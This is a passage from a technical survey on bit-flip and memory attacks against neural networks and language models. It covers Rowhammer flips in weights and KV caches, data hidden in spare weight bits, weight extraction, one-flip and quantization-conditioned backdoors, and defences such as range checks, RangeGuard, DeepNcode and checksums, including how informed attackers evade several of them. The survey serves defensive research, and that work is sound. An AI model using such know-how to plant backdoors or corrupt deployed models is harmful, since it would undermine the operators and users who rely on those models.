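JITterFlip also weakens the protection that high-bandwidth memory seemed to give large models, because it flips a bit in the host's ordinary memory. It could threaten models on data-centre accelerators if the attacker can run a program on the host and the host's memory is vulnerable to bit flips. Quantizing the weights probably makes little difference, since the targeted code controls which work the GPU does, not how it decodes a weight.

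### Flips in the cache of earlier tokens

Many requests to a language model begin with the same instructions from the operator. To save time, a server can process those instructions once and keep the results in a shared part of the KV cache. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, studied single-bit flips in that shared copy. The error affects every later request that uses the copy, for as long as the corrupted copy stays in the cache.

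They simulated the flips in software on Qwen3-8B in BF16. In the main tests, they flipped either the sign bit or the top mantissa bit at 30 random positions. To check that the simulated flips took effect, they also flipped the top exponent bit at three positions, and the answers became incoherent at two. The table gives the results for the mantissa bit, which were close to those for the sign bit.

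| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 59% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice reasoning) | 64% | 3.8% | 6% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 0.3% | 2% |

Few TriviaQA answers changed at all, so the 59% is less alarming than it looks. MMLU-Pro had the highest rate of harm per request, but processing requests in different groups made 1.5% of its answers wrong even without a flip. A single flip therefore does modest harm to each request, but it can affect many requests, and the wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes.

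By default, the server in these tests stores the cache in the model's data type, so a model with four-bit weights and BF16 activations can have a BF16 cache. Quantizing only the weights then doesn't change the cache as a target. Quantizing the cache would limit the largest errors, but an attacker could still flip the sign bit in any signed format.

### Data hidden in spare bits

Floating-point weights have more precision than most networks need, and someone who distributes a model can hide data in the spare bits. The lower 16 bits of an FP32 weight are all mantissa bits, and replacing them changes the weight by less than 1/128, or 0.8%, which would rarely affect accuracy. The 97-megabyte FP32 version of ResNet-50 could hold about 48 megabytes of hidden data this way. That data might be malware, or private records an insider wants to smuggle out.

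The network treats the hidden data as part of its weights, so the data can do nothing until another program extracts it. Hiding data this way therefore only transports it, and an attacker has to combine it with some other attack.

Converting the model to BF16 destroys the hidden data by removing the lower 16 bits of each weight, and rounding to INT8 destroys it too. A quantization-conditioned backdoor is also hidden in this spare precision, but the attacker designs it so that the malicious part remains after rounding.

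The protection works only if the recipient quantizes the model. A distributor who hides data after quantization can still use the lowest bit of each quantized weight. In an eight-bit ResNet-50, those bits can hold about three megabytes. In INT4, changing the lowest bit moves a weight by a seventh of the largest weight in its group, so filling those bits with data would probably ruin the model.

### Reading weights out of memory

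Rowhammer can also reveal data, because whether a cell flips depends partly on the bits in neighbouring rows. Attackers can therefore learn about a victim's data by watching which of their own cells flip. DeepSteal, an attack from 2022, used this effect to recover some bits of a network's weights. The attackers then trained a substitute network whose weights matched those bits. On CIFAR-10, substitutes for residual networks reached more than 90% accuracy.

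According to *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, attacks of this kind also need the network's structure and part of its labelled training data. The substitute network behaves much like the original, but its weights differ, so a bit-flip attacker can't use it to determine exactly which bits to flip.

To copy a model exactly, an attacker must read every stored bit. A million weights fill 977 memory pages in FP32 but 123 in INT4, so quantization reduces the data the attacker must read by up to a factor of eight.

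An attacker who only wants a working copy of an FP32 model can read about eight of each weight's 32 bits. Weights of ordinary size all have the same first four exponent bits, so the attacker needs only the sign, the other four exponent bits and the first few mantissa bits. Three mantissa bits give about the precision of FP8, at which language models lose almost no accuracy. The attacker therefore has to read about as many bits from an FP32 model as from an INT8 one to get a copy of similar quality, though the FP32 bits are spread over four times as many memory pages. These figures are derived from the formats, not from an experiment. The comparison matters only for confidential models, since anyone can download an open one.

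### Which attacks each format favours

The attacks require different kinds of access, so counting them doesn't show which format has the larger attack surface. Someone who quantizes models from strangers is exposed to an attack that requires only that they download one. An operator who trains a model privately and quantizes it with a trusted tool avoids that attack and gains protection against random bit flips. Neither choice prevents attacks on code, caches or the host machine.

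The table shows how replacing FP32 with another weight format affects each attack. "Unaffected" includes cases where the effect is small and cases inferred from how the attack works rather than tested directly.

| Attack | BF16 weights | Quantized weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips in weights | unaffected | hindered | Short codes limit the change |
| Chosen flips that wreck a model | eased | hindered | BF16 doubles the top exponent bits per page; integer codes require a search |
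| Flips in scales | none to attack | opened | One scale affects many weights |
| One-flip backdoors | unaffected | unaffected | One flip is enough in both kinds of model |
| Backdoors despite stray flips | unaffected | eased | Integer models hide accidental damage better |
| Quantization-conditioned backdoors | none shown | opened | Many weights round to one code |
| Tampered quantization tools | none shown | opened | The tool controls the rounding |
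| Flips in compiled code | unaffected | partly hindered | Thousands of vulnerable bits remain |
| Flips in run-time control code | unaffected | unaffected | The attack doesn't touch the weights |
| Flips in the token cache | unaffected | unaffected | The cache has its own format |
| Host takeover through GPU memory | unaffected | unaffected | The attack targets page tables |
| Data hidden in low-order bits | hindered | hindered | Rounding destroys existing data |
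| Reading weights from memory | eased | eased | An exact copy has fewer bits |

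## Defences that depend on the number format

Quantization limits the damage from random faults and simple sabotage, but it can reduce accuracy. An operator who needs that accuracy may be able to keep using floating point safely, because most of its added risk comes from a single bit in each weight.

### Checking the top exponent bit

Trained weights nearly always have magnitudes below 2, so their top exponent bit is 0. If that bit is 1, it has almost certainly flipped, and software can repair the weight by setting the bit back to 0. For example, if a flip turns 0.75 into 2.55 × 10³⁸, this repair restores exactly 0.75.

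Image classifiers have few exceptions to this rule. Abumandour found 13 weights with a top exponent bit of 1 among the 221,794 in a MobileNetV1. In *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) found only two weights outside the range from −2 to 2 in four standard ImageNet classifiers combined. They suggest either keeping a short list of such weights, which loses no accuracy, or clamping them to the range. Clamping lowered AlexNet's accuracy to 56.50% from either 57.55% or 56.55%, as the paper gives both figures for the original accuracy.

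Abumandour tested a version of this check on six small and medium-sized FP32 networks. The software stores the model's smallest and largest weights and resets the top exponent bit of any weight outside that range. The table shows the share of tested weights in which a single bit flip could remove a tenth of the accuracy.

| Network | Vulnerable weights without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
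| AutoEncoder (machine noise) | 65.0% | 0.6% |
| DS-CNN | 52.0% | 7.9% |
| ResNet-8 | 48.7% | 2.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 32.4% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.0% | 0.1% |
| MobileNetV1 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

The check increased running time by 2.5% on average, and by more in larger models. Giving each tensor its own range reduced DS-CNN's share to 6.4%, but also creates more stored limits that an attacker could tamper with.

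A range check can overlook NaN, because any test of whether NaN is greater or less than a number is false. *The Weight of a Bit* reports that electromagnetic pulses applied to a chip turned about 1.3% of the FP32 weights in the affected parts of memory into NaN. Testing the top exponent bit directly avoids this problem, since that bit is always 1 in a NaN.

The check also misses the flips that Li and colleagues used for their backdoors. For example, flipping the lowest exponent bit turns 0.75 into 1.5. The top exponent bit is still 0, and 1.5 may lie well within the model's overall range. If the last layer has its own range and its largest weight is below 1.5, the software can detect the change. But resetting the top exponent bit would not repair the weight, so the software would have to reload the layer.

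Abumandour did not test the check against an attacker who knew of it. Such an attacker could choose flips that keep every weight within its layer's range. Guo and colleagues successfully attacked all seven of their BF16 language models this way. The check removes the billions of easy targets in a large model, but not the in-range flips that an attacker with the exact weights can search for.

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh reduce the damage from flips in the remaining bits by multiplying each layer's weights by a constant that brings the largest to just under 2, then dividing by the same constant after reading the weights from memory. As long as the top exponent bit is 0, no flip can take a stored number to 2 or beyond, so after the division no weight can noticeably exceed the layer's original maximum. This limits floating-point weights in the same way that a shared scale limits integer codes.

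The researchers tested this scaling method with one bit flip per 1,000 bits, assuming that some other mechanism protected the top exponent bit. An FP32 ResNet50 scored 53.8% with its weights scaled to just under 2 and 4.8% with them scaled to 1, compared with 76.2% without faults. Networks in an eight-bit fixed-point format failed more often at this error rate, so the researchers tested them at a tenth of that rate. In these tests, floating point with a protected top exponent bit was more robust and more accurate than the eight-bit format. The method requires one division per weight each time the model reads its weights.

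### RangeGuard

Ko and colleagues propose building a broader check, called RangeGuard, into a GPU's memory controller. It addresses random faults, which are already common in high-bandwidth memory. During a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100 GPUs, Meta had 72 interruptions caused by memory errors that the hardware could not correct. No one has yet carried out a successful Rowhammer attack on high-bandwidth memory in a working accelerator.

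GPU memory typically provides 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data. Ordinary ECC uses them to protect every data bit equally, while RangeGuard uses them to protect only the approximate size of each value. It works in three steps:

1. When the GPU writes a block of data, the controller assigns each value to one of a few ranges and calculates the check bits from the range numbers. It stores the data unchanged, along with the check bits, and discards the range numbers.
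2. When the GPU reads the block, the controller works out the range numbers again from the data. If they don't match the check bits, it calculates which value has left its range and what the correct range was.
3. The controller replaces that value with a fixed representative of the correct range.

One of the paper's examples divides BF16 magnitudes into four ranges: below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and 8 or more. Their representatives are 0.5, 2, 4 and 8. If a flip turns 0.75 into 2.55 × 10³⁸, the controller replaces it with 0.5, an error of 0.25. The repair is less accurate for small weights. A corrupted weight of 0.02 would also become 0.5, which could be half the size of the largest weight in its tensor. Resetting the top exponent bit would restore either weight exactly, but only if no other bit had changed, whereas RangeGuard can handle a value in which every bit is wrong.

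The design has two versions. One uses finer ranges and can repair one 32-bit section of a block, while the other uses coarser ranges and can repair two. In simulations, both handled every fault confined to a single section. The conventional scheme corrected only 0.003% of faults that spread over 32 bits, although it detected almost all the others. Neither version can repair a block corrupted throughout, but they detect 99.998% of these cases.

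The researchers also injected a realistic mix of faults into the weights and activations of ResNet-50, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, all in BF16. Without protection, accuracy fell sharply at about one error per 10⁸ bits in ResNet-50 and one per 10¹⁰ in the Llama models. With RangeGuard, accuracy stayed close to normal up to one error per 10⁷ bits in ResNet-50 and Llama-3.1-8B, and up to one per 10⁶ in Llama-3.2-1B.

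RangeGuard reuses the existing check bits, so it needs no extra storage, and it does not affect accuracy when there are no faults. Each read takes one more clock cycle, which slowed a simulated NVIDIA V100 by 0.008% on average. The larger version needs about 88,000 transistors, less than a millionth of the number in a Blackwell processor. But RangeGuard requires a new memory controller, so operators can't add it to the GPUs they already own.

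Ko and colleagues did not test RangeGuard against an attacker. The four-range example would not stop the published backdoor flip from 0.107 to 1.71, because both values are below 2. Ordinary ECC would repair that flip, since it corrects any single wrong bit. Replacing ECC with RangeGuard could therefore expose a model to one-flip backdoors again, unless error correction inside the memory chip repairs the bit first. A range boundary at 1 would catch these flips, because each moves a weight from below 1 to between 1 and 2. An attacker who knew the boundaries could still look for useful flips within a range.

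### Harder codes for quantized weights

A top-bit check does not work on integer weights, because the top bit of a normal weight can be either 0 or 1. It does work on the scales. In MXFP4, for instance, a scale's top bit is 1 only if the scale is at least 2. The largest weight in the block would then be at least 8. Checking one scale per 32 weights would take little time. To protect the codes, a defender has to make them harder to change or make each change less harmful.

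In *DeepNcode* (2024), Velčický, Breier and colleagues store each weight in a longer code so that software can detect flipped bits. In ordinary four-bit storage, flipping the top bit turns −1 (1111) into 7 (0111). Their seven-bit version stores −1 as 1000110 and 7 as 0111001, so an attacker has to flip all seven bits to make the same change. Any two valid codes differ in at least three bits, so flipping one or two bits of a code always produces an invalid pattern, which the decoding software can detect.

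The team applied three published attacks to small image classifiers. On average, the attacks would have needed up to 7.6 times as many bit flips with four-bit weights and up to 12.4 times as many with eight-bit weights. These figures assume that the attacker changes the weights in the same way as before. An attacker who knew the codes could look for changes that take only three flips each.

DeepNcode doesn't change the model's accuracy or require retraining, but it undoes much of the memory saving from quantization. Once encoded, a four-bit weight takes seven to nine bits, about as many as an INT8 weight, and an eight-bit weight takes 12 to 14. Decoding a four-bit ResNet-20 takes about 37% as long as running it once, so DeepNcode suggests decoding only once every 1,000 runs. The method protects the weight codes but not the scales, and it assumes that attackers cannot alter the decoding program.

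Reducing each weight to one bit can also help. In 2020, He, Rakin and colleagues trained networks with binary weights, so a flip can only switch a weight between two values. According to Abumandour and colleagues, this raised the average number of chosen flips needed to ruin a ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. With one-bit weights, that network fills only about nine memory pages. Even the DDR4 server described earlier has an average of only 1.2 flippable cells per page, so an attacker would be unable to make 541 flips.

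Binary weights require retraining and reduce accuracy. Velčický and colleagues note that a later design, RA-BNN, made the network about four times larger, as large as an ordinary network with two to six bits per weight. Binary networks also keep their biases and normalization parameters in wide formats, so CoarseHammer, which attacks high-precision tensors, can still target them.

### Rotated Robustness

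Some INT8 language models can fail after a single bit flip because the flipped weight multiplies an unusually large activation. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that one flip in Qwen2.5-7B raised perplexity from 6.1 to 428,000. The flipped weight was attached to the input channel with the largest activations in its layer.

One defence rotates the activations, as some quantization methods do to improve accuracy, and applies the matching rotation to the weights in advance. If the rotation mixes a channel fully with 4,095 others, that channel's contribution to the value any one weight multiplies is 64 times smaller, and so is the resulting error if that weight is flipped. This helps only if the format already limits how much a flip can change a weight, since dividing an error of 10³⁸ by 64 would make no practical difference.

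Tests on eight INT8 models measured how many chosen bit flips were needed to raise perplexity above 100, and the search for flips was repeated on each protected model. Unprotected models took 2 to 18 flips. With Rotated Robustness, OPT-125M took 79, Qwen2.5-0.5B took 99, and the other six stayed below the threshold after 100. A general-purpose rotation designed for accurate quantization protected five of the models just as well, so some operators may already have much of this protection without knowing it.

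On an NVIDIA H200 processor, the defence increased storage by 0.1% to 0.6%, the time to process a prompt by 5% to 14%, and the time to generate each token by 0.5% to 10%. It hardly changed perplexity in undamaged models.

Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows every detail of the defence. Reproducing a known one-flip failure in a protected model took between 1,906 and 12,197 flips. But an attacker does not have to reproduce that failure, so the 79 flips that spoiled OPT-125M are a better guide to how many an attack needs. All these tests allow flips only in the weight codes, and exclude scales, embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), normalization weights and the defence's own stored data. Attackers can therefore still use the tensors that made language models easiest to damage in earlier studies.

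### Clipping and random exits

Abumandour and colleagues tested CoarseHammer against two defences that try to contain a fault after it occurs, and neither worked.

Ranger limits each layer's output to the largest value seen on a sample of the training data. It did not lower CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six image and speech networks. INT8 inference already clips each layer's output to a fixed range, and Ranger's limits matched that range in 91% of the layers. A damaged bias holds its channel at one end of the range, which is within Ranger's limits. Stricter limits for each channel substantially reduced the success rate only on ResNet50, from 89.8% to 66.5%. Clipping might be more effective in floating-point models, whose layers often have no upper limit on their outputs.

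Aegis adds classifiers at several depths, giving the network extra exits, and answers each input from a randomly chosen one, so a fault in a late layer can't affect answers that leave the network earlier. With Aegis, the 2019 search by Rakin and colleagues can need up to 38 times as many flips. Against CoarseHammer, the median number of flips needed to reduce ResNet18 to the accuracy of random guessing rose only from 4 to 6, and every run succeeded. Most of the biases that CoarseHammer attacks are near the start of the network and affect at least eight of the nine exits. When the extra classifiers were trained on CoarseHammer's own flips, 99% of runs still succeeded, with a median of 10 flips. For small networks, the added classifiers can take up more than three times as much memory as the original model, according to Velčický and colleagues.

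Protecting the vulnerable tensors directly works much better. Abumandour kept three copies of the high-precision tensors, used majority voting to correct errors, and spread 32 random bit flips across all the copies. At most 0.7% of runs lost at least a tenth of their accuracy, compared with 53% to 100% without the extra copies. An attacker who can choose exact positions could still defeat the vote by flipping the same bit in two copies.

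### Defences that work with any format

An integrity check compares the weights in memory with a checksum calculated before deployment. It can detect both backdoor and destructive bit flips, in FP32 or INT4, without affecting accuracy. How well it works depends on how strong the checksum is and which weights it covers. RADAR, an early example, stores two bits for each group of weights. Liu and Chen found that an attacker who knew the method could keep the checksum unchanged with one extra flip in the same group. HASHTAG uses stronger hashes but checks only the layers that a gradient-based search would attack, so CoarseHammer can evade it.

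Checking everything before each answer can be slow. On the H200, RADAR more than doubled the time Mistral-Nemo took to generate a token, adding about 72 milliseconds. Running the same check once a minute would take only about 0.1% of the processor's time, but an attacker would have up to a minute to use the altered model. That could be long enough, since CoarseHammer takes about half a minute and a backdoor may need to work only once.

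Velčický and colleagues underestimate how much time a defender has between checks. They say an attack that needs about 36 flips would take 11 seconds at 0.31 flips per second, but at that rate it would take almost two minutes. Newer attacks are faster. CoarseHammer caused about 130 flips in a language model in half a minute, although it did not have to hit specific bits.

An operator who detects a problem and has a clean copy of the model can reload it, which is quick for a small classifier. For large language models, Karamat and colleagues designed BitFlipScope to find the damaged part first. When a clean copy is available, BitFlipScope compares the damaged model's intermediate results with the clean copy's, finds the block where they diverge and replaces only the corrupted tensor. This restored full accuracy in every test.

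When no clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope makes each block's contribution slightly stronger or weaker and measures how much the model's error changes. The error changes far more for the damaged block than for the others, and the software then switches that block off. In an eight-bit Llama with three billion parameters, one bit flip reduced MMLU accuracy from 61% to 3.2%, and switching off the damaged block restored it to 51%. In an eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%. The search takes between 64 and 256 runs through a set of test questions. It would probably miss a backdoor, which hardly changes the error on ordinary questions, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who tries to evade it.

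Isolation prevents the flips themselves. ZebRAM places unused rows around every row of data, which can take up to half of the memory. Citadel keeps different programs' data physically apart and uses 7.2% more memory on average. Abumandour and colleagues write that either would stop any Rowhammer attack from one program on another, including CoarseHammer, but they did not test this. An operator can also run the model on a dedicated machine. Isolation does not affect accuracy, but it does not protect against random faults or intruders who already have permission to write to the model's memory.

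| Defence | Extra memory | Extra time | Accuracy cost | Tested against an attacker who knows of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check on FP32 weights | two numbers per model | 2.5% | none | no |
| RangeGuard | none | 0.008%, simulated | none | no |
| DeepNcode | 50% to 125% | 37% if decoded for every run | none | only with converted older attacks |
| Rotated Robustness | 0.1% to 0.6% | 0.5% to 14% | almost none | yes, but only for weight codes |
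| Three copies of high-precision tensors | up to 8.2% | 0.3% | none | only with random flips |
| RADAR checksums | 0.05% | up to 131% per token | none | yes, and two flips defeated it |
| BitFlipScope without a clean copy | none | 64 to 256 test runs after a fault | 10 to 13 points after a fault | no |

### Whether to quantize for security

Operators of large language models rarely face this choice. These models lose almost no accuracy with eight-bit weights, and operators have other reasons to use them. They therefore gain the added resistance to random faults without giving up anything more for it, provided that they also protect the scales and high-precision tensors.

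The choice between quantizing a model and keeping it in full precision matters for a small model that loses accuracy when quantized. If the concern is random faults or crude sabotage, a check on the top exponent bit of the full-precision weights removes most of the danger, adds a few percent to running time and does not reduce accuracy. Quantizing the model for the same protection would be hard to justify if it lost even one point of accuracy. The evidence for this check comes from networks with at most a few tens of millions of weights, and nobody has measured how much it slows a large language model.

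Quantization still has some advantage against an attacker who has the exact weights. When Guo and colleagues counted only flips that a range check would miss, quantization reduced the number of critical bits in four of their seven models. But such an attacker needs only one usable bit, so the reduction is a weak reason to accept quantization's lower accuracy.

Quantization protects even less against backdoors, since a single bit flip can plant one in either format and unintended damage is harder to notice in an integer model. ECC, isolation and frequent checks of everything in the model's memory are better defences against backdoors, and they work equally well with floating-point weights.
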